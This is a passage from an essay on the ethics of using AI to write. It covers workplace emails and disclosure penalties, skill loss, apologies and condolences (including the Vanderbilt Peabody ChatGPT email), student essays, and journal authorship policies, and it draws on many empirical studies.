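A reader may also think less of the sender. In *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, the business communication researchers Anthony Coman and Peter Cardon first had 887 working adults assess three types of AI-generated messages, with and without a statement that AI had written them. Participants generally viewed the messages themselves favourably in every condition.

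The two researchers then studied the sender in *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025). According to Dolan (2025) in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere, caring*, each of 1,158 full-time US professionals read one of eight scenarios about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The sender was either the participant or the participant's supervisor. AI had either lightly edited the email or written most of it from a short prompt, which some participants could see.

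When a supervisor had used little AI, 93% of participants agreed that the supervisor was the email's author. That fell to 25% when AI had written most of the email and participants couldn't see the prompt. More than 80% thought a supervisor who used little AI was sincere, compared with about 40% for one who used a lot. Supervisors who used a lot of AI also seemed less caring and less confident, and some participants wondered why a manager would need help with such a simple email. Yet the heavily assisted emails scored the same or slightly better on effectiveness.

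Most participants were still comfortable with supervisors using AI for this kind of email, even when it did most of the writing. So a fair number must have accepted the practice while doubting the supervisor's sincerity. A manager who asked her staff whether they minded could easily miss those doubts.

Someone who uses AI to write work emails might misjudge how others will see it if she relies on her own experience. CORDIS's *Should AI write your work emails?*, an article from the European Commission's research news service, quotes Coman as saying that people rate their own AI use about the same whether they use a little or a lot, but that the amount matters when they judge other people.

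These numbers are not a reliable guide to all office email. Cardon and Coman tested only a congratulation, and many of their participants said that AI suited reminders and factual updates better than praise or support. A congratulation is low-stakes in that an error does little harm, but like an apology or a condolence note, it is partly meant to show that the manager noticed and cared. The scenarios also made the use of AI obvious, whereas recipients of real email usually have to guess.

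### The trust penalty for disclosure

Telling the reader that AI helped to write a text (disclosure) can reduce trust in the writer, even though it seems like the honest way to remove the guesswork. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. People who disclosed AI use were consistently trusted less.

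Trust fell by similar amounts in quite different jobs. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed the use of AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. *I Use AI at Work*, Schilke and Reimann's summary for the Mexican business school EGADE, reports that they also found the effect for routine emails and for weightier texts like application letters. The wording of the disclosure made no difference. People with positive attitudes to technology penalised the sender somewhat less, but people who used AI often did not.

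Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar pattern in a preregistered experiment with 547 participants. They report what they call an "AI penalty" both for messages that AI had written entirely and for those it had only helped to write. Participants in Coman and Cardon's earlier study liked AI-generated messages even when told that AI had written them. The two sets of results are compatible because people can think well of an email and less well of whoever sent it.

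Schilke and Reimann found that people lost the most trust when others exposed their undisclosed use of AI. Suppose a sender loses an amount of trust *D* by disclosing her use and a larger amount *E* by being exposed. She then loses less on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below *D*/*E*. Hardly anyone investigates who wrote a reminder about timesheets, so a sender who cares only about her reputation will usually keep quiet. This explains why people conceal their use of AI, but it doesn't make concealment acceptable.

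The penalty for disclosing AI use may shrink as AI becomes ordinary, although Schilke and Reimann say this is unclear. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, they trace the penalty to three impressions. A person who discloses AI use seems to be working in an unusual way, less committed to the job and less authentic. The first impression should fade now that about half of US workers use AI in their jobs. The other two could last much longer, because a colleague may think a person made little effort even if everyone else makes little effort too.

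For reminders and room bookings, a shared understanding might work better than a notice on every email. If everyone in an office assumes that AI drafts such messages, a sender who doesn't mention using it isn't misleading anyone. Schilke and Reimann suggest something similar, a workplace culture that treats AI use as normal and legitimate.

### Whether easy emails keep people in practice

Delegating a single reminder takes away no practice worth keeping, but someone who delegates every email for five years may be out of practice when a client threatens to sue. Because the stakes rule applies to one text at a time, a person can follow it for every email without considering the combined effect.

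The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave a human operator to take over when something unusual happens. The operator needs more skill than usual at that point, but has had less chance to practise. Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running them by hand, which later operators would never acquire. Similarly, a manager who has written hundreds of refusals can probably delegate the easy ones for years, but a trainee who delegates them from the start may have to learn on a difficult one.

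Research on pilots suggests which skills people might lose first if AI writes their email. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If writing is similar, people who delegate their email will still write good sentences but may get worse at working out what an angry client needs to hear. This is only a guess, because flying and writing are so different.

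The evidence from office work is more direct but weaker. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used AI at work. Workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that AI could do the task, and more when they were confident in their own ability. Lee and colleagues worry that people will rely on AI for routine and low-stakes tasks and so lose the practice they need for important ones.

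That may happen, but the survey can't show it. It recorded what people said about their own thinking and didn't test their abilities or follow them over time. The stakes rule also recommends thinking less about trivial emails. To support Bainbridge's argument, researchers would have to show that people who delegate easy emails later write difficult ones less well. Nobody in this survey had to write a difficult email.

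*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes what heavy delegation might look like. The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, partly by how far users handed over decisions and actions that ought to express their own values. To explain a "moderate" level to the classifier, they described a user who asks AI to answer a work email, calls the 300-word reply perfect, says they will send it, and returns ten minutes later with the next email. In another example, a professional starts by checking whether to send a client a status update and ends up asking whether 11am or 3pm would be better, despite repeated gut feelings to the contrary.

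Both people are examples written for the classifier, so they aren't evidence that such users are common. Under the same instructions, ordinary help with work emails counts as no concern if the emails don't involve personal values and the user makes the important decisions. About 13,000 of the conversations, or just under 1%, reached the moderate level or higher on this measure, most often in connection with personal relationships. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether anybody became more dependent over time.

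They also argue that people can lose a skill without losing power. A sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go. In their view, the loss matters only if she needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values.

People usually compare AI writing tools to calculators, which on the whole did not ruin children's arithmetic as many teachers had feared. Aimee Ellington (2003) combined the results of 54 studies of school mathematics and found that calculators did not hinder pupils' skills, and improved them when pupils used calculators in both lessons and tests. Word processors did change how people wrote, though few people now think writers should have stayed with paper. Yukita and colleagues cite research from the 1980s in which writers who moved from paper to a screen planned less, reread more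 and remembered less of their own text.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because children with calculators still have mathematics lessons, whereas most office workers get no lessons in how to refuse a request or calm a client and learn by writing the easy versions first. An employer could have new staff write their own routine emails for a year or so. Hannigan and colleagues' suggestion that staff occasionally do some work by hand would help experienced staff.

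### Whether everyone's email becomes the same

Another worry is that many people using the same few models will start to write alike. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with the language model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned using human feedback. Different people's essays became more similar with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. The similarity came mainly from the model's text, while the sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as those of people writing alone. So people's writing should become more alike as they delegate more of it.

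Similarly, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* that the ideas of people who used ChatGPT were more alike than those of people who used a different creativity aid. Both experiments used models that are now very old, and neither involved email, so they don't show how uniform office messages have become.

Uniform writing is acceptable in routine email, though people have complained about it in both templates and AI text. Readers don't expect originality in a closing like "Yours sincerely", and they can find the date faster if every meeting invitation has the same layout.

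Uniformity does more harm where readers learn something from the differences between messages. A director who gets weekly updates from ten project leaders might notice that one of them, usually chatty, has sent two curt lines, and call to find out what has gone wrong. If all ten have AI turn their notes into similar cheerful paragraphs, she may not find out until the project is late. A printed form would be less likely to mislead her, because she wouldn't expect to learn anything from its tone about the person who filled it in.

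## Apologies, condolences and wedding vows

In February 2023, a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. On 16 February, the Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College sent students a five-paragraph message about the shooting and the need for a safe and inclusive community. The office disclosed in a line at the bottom that it had used ChatGPT to paraphrase the text.

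The email was bland. The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023) reports that it mentioned Peabody once, used no other term specific to Vanderbilt, and referred to several Michigan shootings when there had been only one. None of the students the newspaper quoted complained about that error. One, whose sister attended Michigan State, called the use of ChatGPT "disgusting". A recent graduate saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about togetherness. A student quoted in the South China Morning Post thought the university sent the email out of obligation rather than care.

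Nicole Joseph, the associate dean responsible, apologised the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023) quotes her apology, in which she stood by the email's message of inclusivity but called the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment". BuzzFeed News' *Vanderbilt University Staff Apologized For Using AI To Write An Email* reports that she and an assistant dean stepped back from the office while the college reviewed the incident.

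The college apologised for how it had produced the email, not for its content. A rule that judged the stakes only by the harm an error could do would have allowed this email, since its one error did no harm.

### How people judge the sender

*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) found similar reactions in six preregistered studies with 3,935 British participants. The participants judged people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT for tasks ranging from computer code, recipes and daily schedules to love letters, apologies, marriage proposals and wedding vows. They judged the work itself and how caring, authentic, trustworthy and lazy the user seemed.

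Using AI often lowered people's opinion of the user, but much less for practical tasks than for socio-relational tasks, which maintain a relationship between people. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, adds that people thought less of the user even when the writing was good. According to the paper's preprint, the researchers also varied whether the person used AI as a tool or handed over the whole task, and whether she acknowledged it. People still thought less of someone who finished a personal message herself, gave good reasons for using AI and was honest about it.

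Claessens and colleagues trace this to effort. When a sender saved effort, people thought the message was less truly her own and that she cared less about it. Saving effort didn't consistently harm her reputation on other kinds of tasks, so a general dislike of laziness can't fully explain this.

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, measured the effect for short text messages. They asked 280 participants to imagine working on a neighbourhood event with a friend, John, who then sent them an apology, thanks, blame or a boast. About half saw a note that John had written parts of the message with the help of AI. Participants rated his warmth, which combined traits such as kindness and trustworthiness, from 1 to 7.

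| John's message | Warmth without the AI note | Warmth with the AI note |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |

The note lowered John's ratings by about a point when he apologised, but not when he blamed or boasted (the small rises there could be chance). Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence about its sender, rather than as evidence that he is cold. About half of the reasons participants gave for John's use of AI were that he needed help finding the right words, and only nine of 145 were that he didn't care.

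In *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023), people were less willing to forgive a colleague who had used AI tools to apologise, and admitting it didn't help. *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness through emotions*, an experiment with 464 people, found that apologies seemed less sincere when people thought AI had written them.

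The quality of the text doesn't explain any of this, because ChatGPT wrote all of John's messages, including those without the note. *The illusion of empathy* (Dorigoni and Giardino, 2025) cites work by Ovsyannikova and colleagues in which people rated AI's empathetic messages as more compassionate than human ones.

People also don't seem to notice AI unprompted. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) showed 647 Americans a ChatGPT-drafted email from "Alex", such as a thank-you from a close friend or an application to be a nanny. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, and his average standardised score was 0.39 when they were told he had written the email himself, −0.94 when told AI had written it all, and 0.43 when told nothing. Those told nothing apparently assumed he had written it, although 46% of the whole sample had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.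 Molnar's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* describes a later version with more than 1,300 participants and an apology among the messages, which again found a large penalty for known AI use.

If the Peabody office had left out its note, many students would probably have taken the email for an ordinary official statement. But nearly all these experiments use imagined scenarios. Someone reading an apology from her sister has years of other evidence about her sister, and may be more forgiving than the participants were, or much less.

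### The sincerity argument

Suppose Maria promised to drive her friend Ben home from hospital and forgot. The argument against letting AI write her apology goes like this:

1. Ben wants to know whether Maria understands what she did and cares about it, but he can't observe either directly.
2. He can read her message. If she describes what it was like for him to wait in the lobby after an operation, she has probably thought about it from his side.
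3. A friend who didn't care would be unlikely to go to that trouble, so the message is evidence that Maria cares.
4. AI can produce a similar message in seconds from a one-line request.
5. If Ben knows that she used AI in this way, the message tells him very little about whether she cares, even if every word is apt.

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) gives a general version of this argument. It uses "mental proof" to mean an observable action that shows something about the mind of the person who takes it. In this account, an apology has to show that the offender understands the harm and values the relationship enough to make an effort. A heartfelt apology for the wrong thing fails, and so does an accurate one that looks effortless. AI undermines both kinds of proof because it lets an offender describe a harm she hasn't understood, with almost no effort.

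Suppose Ben initially thinks Maria is as likely to care as not. If a friend who cared would send such an apology 60% of the time, and one who didn't would send it 20% of the time, receiving it raises the chance that she cares to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If AI makes the apology so easy to write that both kinds of friend would send it 60% of the time, the chance stays at 50%, and the apology gives Ben no evidence that she cares.

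Khadpe and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern in a separate study of 119 people. They asked participants how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did. They calculated a score by dividing the rating for the warm person by the sum of the two ratings. John's apology scored 0.75 on average without the AI note and 0.50 with it. Participants considered the AI-assisted apology about equally likely to come from either kind of person, though their ratings aren't real probabilities.

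Some uses of AI are still acceptable under this argument. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that if a tool only halves everyone's effort, some of the difference between senders remains. Ben may also learn more from what Maria does next, such as turning up early for his next appointment.

*ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, a philosophical essay from the Prindle Institute on the Peabody email, makes the stronger claim that working out how to express love or thanks is itself an act of love or appreciation. On this view, Maria's apology lacks something even if Ben never learns how she wrote it. Under the argument from evidence, the concern when he doesn't know is that he will trust the message too much.

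Delegation can also hurt people who write their own messages. When Zhu and Molnar told participants that Alex's email might or might not be AI-generated, his rating fell from 0.39 to 0.13. If readers average their impressions of a human-written and an AI-generated email, weighted by how likely they think each is, this drop fits a suspicion of about 19% that Alex used AI. At a suspicion of 50%, the same calculation gives him a rating of about −0.28, even if he wrote every word. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect this kind of loss to fall hardest on people with no reputation or institution behind them, such as a student in a poor country who writes to a professor she has never met.

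### Cards, ghostwriters and borrowed vows

People have long sent greeting cards with verses they didn't write, and few recipients feel cheated. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) reports five experiments in which people imagined sending emotional messages to loved ones. They felt guilty about using AI and equally guilty about having a friend secretly write the message, but not about sending preprinted cards. Givi and colleagues attribute the difference to honesty, since everyone knows that the sender of a card didn't write it.

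That explains the sender's guilt better than the reader's disappointment. If secrecy were the only problem, readers should accept an AI apology much as they accept a card, once the sender admits to using AI. Yet the admission didn't help in Glikson and Asscher's experiments, and honest users were still penalized in those of Claessens and colleagues. This is probably because most people expect a card to show only that the sender remembered the date and chose something suitable. A long personal letter leads the reader to expect more, and a note about AI at the bottom takes much of that away.

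When readers expect the sender's own words, they react to a human ghostwriter about as badly as they do to AI. Dorigoni and Giardino showed people a short note from a woman called Roberta to a friend in hospital, who had either just given birth or was dying. Participants rated the note's authenticity on a five-point scale before and after learning who wrote it. The average rating fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when they learned that ChatGPT had written it, and from 3.80 to 2.15 when they learned that Roberta had asked a florist to write it. It rose from 3.83 to 4.35 when they learned that Roberta had written it herself. Only 40 people saw each version, but the two falls are large and almost the same size.

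Wei, Kang and Liu found something similar in *What if I Use Help for This?*, where 114 Americans judged 25 things that friends do for each other. The more sincerity an activity needed, the less acceptable people found outside help with it, though the link was modest. Their objections to help from AI correlated strongly (0.81) with their objections to help from strangers online. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897), Roxane falls in love with Christian partly through letters that Cyrano wrote. The letters are sincere, but they express Cyrano's thoughts and feelings rather than Christian's.

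A personal message may fall short even if the sender wrote it. In an example from the Prindle Institute, someone sends a new partner a love letter written for the previous one. The sender wrote every word and may have worked hard on it, but was thinking of somebody else. This suggests that readers want the writer to have been thinking of them in particular, and that effort matters mainly as a sign of that attention. The Peabody email would have been weak in this respect even if a dean had written it, because almost nothing in it was specific to the students who received it.

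A writer in The Daily Wire recommends the traditional wedding vows she took from the Anglican Book of Common Prayer. Couples have repeated them for centuries, and nobody thinks less of a bride for not having composed them. A vow is a promise that binds the person who makes it, whoever chose the wording, so using AI doesn't make it less binding. But couples who write their own vows usually also want to say how they see each other. Collins mentions a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner had used ChatGPT for his vows. She may have had no doubt that he meant the promise but still wanted to know what he would say about her.

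### When the sender can't find the words

The sincerity argument is hardest on people who care a great deal but write badly or can't write in the reader's language. The University of Melbourne's *Don't let AI give your eulogy* opposes AI in such speeches but concedes that it can be a lifeline for people who have dyslexia, are writing in a second or third language, or are under stress. The Prindle Institute adds that letting AI draft a sympathy letter might be a mercy if writing one would force somebody to relive an earlier loss.

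Much depends on what the sender leaves to the AI. If Maria writes in broken English that she forgot Ben, left him waiting in pain and should have set an alarm, and AI corrects her English, the understanding of what she did wrong is still hers. In Glikson and Asscher's experiments, apologies seemed no less authentic when the sender used only one of three available AI tools. That result is consistent with a distinction between help with wording and help with the thought behind it.

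InsideHook's *The "Agony" or ChatGPT* describes a harder case, in which a woman who had never given a wedding speech had ChatGPT write a five-minute toast for her sister's wedding and used most of it word for word. ChatGPT's help was roughly what an articulate friend might have given if she supplied the memories and said what her sister meant to her. But if ChatGPT supplied the sentiments too, the guests heard its version of sisterly affection instead of hers.

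The reader usually can't tell these cases apart. Givi and colleagues advise senders to add details that only they would know, which helps because AI can't supply such details unless the sender has thought of them. But someone who finds writing difficult still has to prove that she cares, which is unfair because the reader would have assumed it of a fluent writer.

### Whether harm to a relationship is another stake

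A defender of the stakes rule could count damage to a relationship as one of the stakes. A marriage matters a great deal, so the rule would warn against AI-written wedding vows much more strongly than against an AI-written birthday message to an acquaintance. This fits some of the evidence, since people in Givi and colleagues' experiments felt less guilty when the recipient was an acquaintance.

However, the graded version of the rule requires more careful checking when the stakes are higher, and checking helps little here because an apt apology contains no error to catch. Maria can rewrite the draft until it reflects her own thoughts, which would help, but then she is doing the work she delegated.

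A rule that counts only the damage done if Ben finds out is also a bad one, because it would give Maria a reason to deceive him. She could lower the risk by hiding her use of AI well, like the office worker who keeps quiet about it because exposure is unlikely.

The defender might reply that Ben loses something even if he never finds out, because he wrongly believes that Maria thought about him. That is reasonable, but it treats the missing attention as a loss in itself. We would then have to decide which messages ought to contain the sender's own thought before we could judge the stakes, and the rule was supposed to answer that question.

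How much AI use matters also doesn't depend only on how important a message is to a relationship. John's blame could damage a friendship at least as much as his apology could repair it, yet the AI note reduced his warmth only for the apology. Similarly, a man might have AI draft a letter asking an insurer to pay for his wife's surgery. Much depends on that letter, but his wife will probably be pleased if it works, and she may be more upset to learn that AI wrote his thank-you note for a scarf.

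If "stakes" covers every reason a reader might mind, the rule means only that people shouldn't delegate when there is a good reason not to. Stating the reason makes the rule useful again. People should not let AI supply the thought in a message meant to show they thought about someone. This applies to both the note about the scarf and the wedding vows, though breaking the rule matters far more for the vows.

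### Whether disapproval shows that something is wrong

Experiments can show that people think less of someone who delegates an apology, but not that the person did anything wrong. Etiquette writers once considered a typed letter of condolence rude, and most people now would see little wrong with it. Some of the present dislike of AI could fade in the same way.

Deception is more plausibly a real wrong. A groom who lets his bride believe he wrote his AI-generated vows himself misleads her about something she cares about, even if she never suspects it. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that he will often go undetected, and then there will be no disapproval to measure.

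Apologies raise a further problem that honesty doesn't solve. Someone who apologises claims to understand what she did. If AI has listed harms she never thought about, she has no grounds for that claim. She could gain them by reading the draft and recognising that it is true, and a chatbot might even help her see what she had missed. But if she forwards the draft without thinking, she hasn't really apologised, whatever the recipient thinks.

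The Peabody email is less clearly wrong than either of these cases. The office told students that it had used ChatGPT, and it had not done them any harm that it needed to understand. The Prindle Institute points out that university staff usually adapt such letters from earlier ones and pass them round for light editing, and it doubts that there was much to apologise for. One student told The Vanderbilt Hustler that universities put out empty statements whenever something terrible happens, and that this one had only made the emptiness obvious. His complaint would also apply to many letters written by people. The email still failed, because its only purpose was to make students feel that somebody at the college was thinking of them.

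People can also disapprove when the sender has done nothing wrong. A man with dyslexia might spend an evening explaining to a chatbot exactly how he let his brother down, then correct the draft until it is true. He has done the thinking that an apology requires, but his brother may well decide the apology was insincere if he learns only that a chatbot helped write it.

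## Student essays and scholarly papers

A mistake in an undergraduate essay on free will harms almost nobody. A teacher notices it, writes a comment and takes off a few marks. Judged by the harm an error could do, the essay is about as safe to delegate as the team invitation, yet many teachers forbid students to use AI for it. Errors in scholarly papers can do much more harm, but editors who restrict AI often do so for reasons that have little to do with errors, such as wanting to know whose work they are publishing.

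### The duty to do one's own thinking

Aylsworth and Castro (2024) argue in *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?* that students have a moral duty to write their own humanities papers. They mean papers that weigh the reasons for a substantial conclusion, such as "eating meat is wrong."

The two philosophers find most of the usual objections to AI essays too weak. More reliable chatbots would remove the problem of invented references. Whether using AI is cheating depends on the rules, and some teachers already allow it if students are open about it. Students may lose the ability to write unaided, but people have lost many abilities, such as changing a typewriter ribbon, without being worse off. Drivers with GPS manage without memorising the 25,000 streets that London taxi drivers spend years learning. Employers who take a degree as proof that a graduate can write may in time stop caring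 whether she can do it alone.

The slogan "writing is thinking", which resembles Magnus's case against AI drafts, comes closer to giving a reason to write without AI. Aylsworth and Castro consider it incomplete because it doesn't explain why this kind of thinking matters. Counting the blades of grass in a garden also takes concentration, but nobody has a duty to do it.

Their own explanation comes from Immanuel Kant, who used "humanity" for a person's capacity to set and pursue her own ends, and held that people must respect it in themselves as well as in others. Aylsworth and Castro defend its special value by pointing out that anyone who denies it must weigh reasons for doing so, which relies on that capacity. Respecting it means practising the skills it consists of, above all judging which ends are worth having. Spelling and navigating to work aren't among those skills, so people can leave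 them to machines.

Kant would call this duty imperfect, meaning that a person must act on it sometimes and to some extent but has some choice about when. A student could therefore say that she will examine her values next year. Aylsworth and Castro answer with a test they call "if not now, when". They borrow an example from David Velleman, in which someone who swims two mornings a week wakes up on a swimming day with nothing better to do but doesn't feel like going. If not feeling like it is enough reason for him to stay in bed, he was never committed to swimming. A student with an essay to write on Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* has time to think about a subject that might change how she lives, and an expert who will comment on her reasoning. She may never have both again. If she hands the essay to ChatGPT without a good reason, she isn't committed to thinking for herself.

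The argument does not apply to most other writing. In one of their examples, an academic gives ChatGPT her boarding passes and hotel receipts, has it write the travel summary for her reimbursement, proofreads it and sends it in. They see nothing wrong with that, although a mistake in the summary, unlike one in the essay, could cost somebody money. They also accept that experts can improve by working with AI, as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen may have done, because experts have already mastered the skill. For some student assignments, though, they would ban even help with awkward sentences, because students could use that permission to excuse taking much more help, and some would deceive themselves about how much they were taking.

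The duty also depends on worthwhile assignments. Teachers have to set questions that make students examine their commitments and comment carefully on the answers, and administrators and legislators have to make that possible. On this account, a student in a class of 300 who will get a mark and no comments has a much weaker duty, and possibly none.

The Kantian argument has other weak points. Relying on a capacity in an argument shows that a person needs it, but not that it outweighs pleasure or convenience. And an imperfect duty might let a student skip her tenth philosophy essay, since it is hardly a unique opportunity. But someone who rejects Kant can still accept that the teacher set the essay to exercise the student's judgement, and that an AI essay doesn't exercise it.

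The stakes rule is about what people lose if a text is wrong. A student who has ChatGPT write her essay misses the practice even if the essay is perfect, and checking it for errors gives her little of that practice back. A defender of the rule may reply that she has "a great deal at stake", a phrase Aylsworth and Castro use themselves, but the rule doesn't cover lost practice.

### "Low-stakes writing" in the classroom

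Teachers use the phrase "low-stakes writing" for ungraded or lightly graded work. In *ChatGPT, The CUPID Model, and Low-Stakes Writing*, Landers recommends it to philosophy teachers to discourage AI use. In a "media journal", for example, students spend 100 to 300 words connecting an idea from class to a film, podcast or news story they have come across. A course might have four such pieces worth 10% each and two handwritten in-class exams worth 30% each.

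Landers draws on a study of why students get other people to do their coursework. The most common reason was that they couldn't keep going with a long or tedious task, and the next was that they felt the work was too hard for them. An assignment to write one paragraph about a superhero film avoids both problems, and a student who writes it herself still has to understand the idea well enough to recognise it outside class.

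"Low-stakes" describes both the text an office worker may delegate to AI and the assignments a student should write herself. Teachers use it for work that has little effect on a student's grade, which gives the student less reason to cheat.

These assignments may not work as well now as they did when Landers wrote. At the time, ChatGPT gave no sources and avoided personal stories, and Landers argued that students would save little time by using it on a task that takes half an hour. A chatbot can now supply the film, the connection and a convincing personal reaction in seconds. A student may also decide that an assignment that counts for so little isn't worth her effort. Landers has used these assignments for three years but gives no figures on whether they reduced AI use.

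*Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,619 data analysis reports that students wrote for an introductory course at Carnegie Mellon University between 2021 and 2025. Although the instructions told students to submit their own work and words, their style moved closer to that of AI text after chatbots became common, especially in the first and last fifths of the reports (roughly the introduction and conclusion). It also moved closer to the style of published statisticians.

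The reports may therefore have improved while the students who submitted them learned less. The comparison can't show this directly, because it doesn't measure what students learned or identify who wrote a particular report. Colando and colleagues suggest smaller assignments aimed at one skill, such as structuring an introduction.

### Which phases of writing students object to

In *From Brainstorming to Editing*, a study presented in April 2026, 109 undergraduates at a large American public university rated the ethics of using AI in six phases of writing. They considered drafting the least ethical use, followed by brainstorming. They found outlining and researching the most acceptable, but rated even those close to the middle of the scale. Eleven of the 15 comparisons between phases showed a statistically significant difference. The results are preliminary, and the researchers were still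 collecting data.

A rule based on errors would rank the phases in nearly the opposite order. A false or silly suggestion does the least harm during brainstorming, because the student can ignore it. Fabricated citations get in during research. The students seem to have cared more about whether the ideas and sentences were their own, although that doesn't explain why they were fairly relaxed about outlining, which also takes a good deal of thought.

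Students' own accounts are broadly consistent with this. *How Software Engineering Students Use LLMs to Write Research Papers* (2026) describes 146 disclosure statements, most of which mention help with presentation and the quality of the writing. Fewer students mentioned help with ideas, though they may have been more willing to report uses they thought harmless.

### Making students answer for AI's mistakes

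A common compromise lets students use AI as long as they take responsibility for the accuracy of its output. Flenady and Sparrow (2025), in *Cut the bullshit*, call this "pedagogically perverse". Suppose a second-year student asks a chatbot to explain Kant's views on lying. She can check that the books it cites exist, but she probably can't tell whether a Kant scholar would accept its interpretation. Learning to tell is part of why she is taking the course.

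They argue that people can be held responsible for what they say, even when they carelessly fail to back it up, but a chatbot can't. The whole responsibility therefore falls on the student, who is the person least able to bear it. She would share it with a human tutor or a fellow student.

Some education researchers suggest teaching students to judge AI output by the standards of their discipline. Flenady and Sparrow think this is an improvement, but they argue that students come to care about those standards because teachers hold them to them and accept criticism in return. If AI also tutors students and marks their work, students may lose that reason to care.

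The objection that students can't fully assess what AI writes is less decisive because they have always relied on books they couldn't fully assess. But a book has a named author, and usually an editor, who answers for it, so a student who repeats a respected textbook's mistake has an excuse that a student who repeats a chatbot's mistake does not. The objection is strongest when AI supplies the claims and much weaker when it corrects the grammar of claims the student worked out herself. It also applies less to a consultant, whose clients pay her because she can judge such claims.

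### Credit for borrowed words

Scholars have the training that students lack, so much of the argument about scholars' use of AI is about credit. In 2025, Douglas Portmore, editor-in-chief of the philosophy journal *Ethics*, proposed guidelines, which Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* reproduces. An author who borrowed text from AI would put it in quotation marks, as if a person had written it. An author who used AI only for editing would say so in the acknowledgements, as she would thank a copy-editor. If AI suggested an objection to an author's argument, she would cite the tool and ideally also find the philosopher who first raised the objection, since the model may well have been trained on that person's work.

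The philosopher Brian Weatherson replied that this asks too much. He wrote that most submissions come from graduate students or recent graduates, who have had a lot of help from their advisers, and that nobody puts an adviser's rewording in quotation marks and cites the meeting. The requirement would therefore mean either that authors should start doing so or that chatbots need a stricter rule than advisers, and Weatherson accepted neither. One commenter answered that a large block of generated text is more like a passage from a book than like feedback. Another thought that taking an adviser's sentences was already slightly improper and should not be a model for what to allow with AI.

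According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, the journal's official policy is that presenting AI's sentences, or a list of objections it generated, as one's own is plagiarism. Authors must disclose such content, but the editors prefer original ideas, so crediting AI with an insight may still reduce an author's chance of publication. Portmore was more relaxed about editing than before, writing in the comments that having ChatGPT tidy one's own sentences isn't dishonest, even without acknowledgement, because the author is still conveying her ideas in her own words.

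### Whether directing an AI counts as authorship

*Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more permissive conclusion by considering what senior researchers already do. In its example, Professor Smith gives a junior researcher, Charlie, a thesis, a rough structure and some references. Charlie writes a draft and revises it in response to Smith's criticism. Smith then checks the argument and the citations and adds her name. Professor Jones does the same, except that her "Charlie" is a language model, which she declares when she submits the paper. Hurshman and colleagues argue that if Smith is an author, then so is Jones, although Jones wrote none of the words.

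Smith is an author under the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which are widely accepted in medicine and bioethics. They require an author to contribute substantially to the work's design or data, draft or critically revise the text, approve the final version, and agree to answer for the work. Requiring every author to write some of the text would exclude many of the more than 15,000 people listed as authors on a 2021 paper about COVID-19 vaccines.

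The comparison is harder to defend when it comes to responsibility. The human Charlie can answer for his own sentences but the model can't, so Jones has to vouch for every sentence. Hurshman and colleagues accept this, and suggest that if she does it properly, she may be more of an author than Smith. They claim only that Jones counts as an author, and treat whether researchers ought to work this way as a separate question, partly because junior researchers could lose jobs and mentoring.

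Jones also does far more than someone who asks for "a paper on vaccine ethics" and approves the result without contributing to the design of the work. Jones needs her declaration more than Smith does, because readers of Smith's paper can see Charlie's name on it. Under Portmore's original guidelines, most of Jones's article would have to appear in quotation marks.

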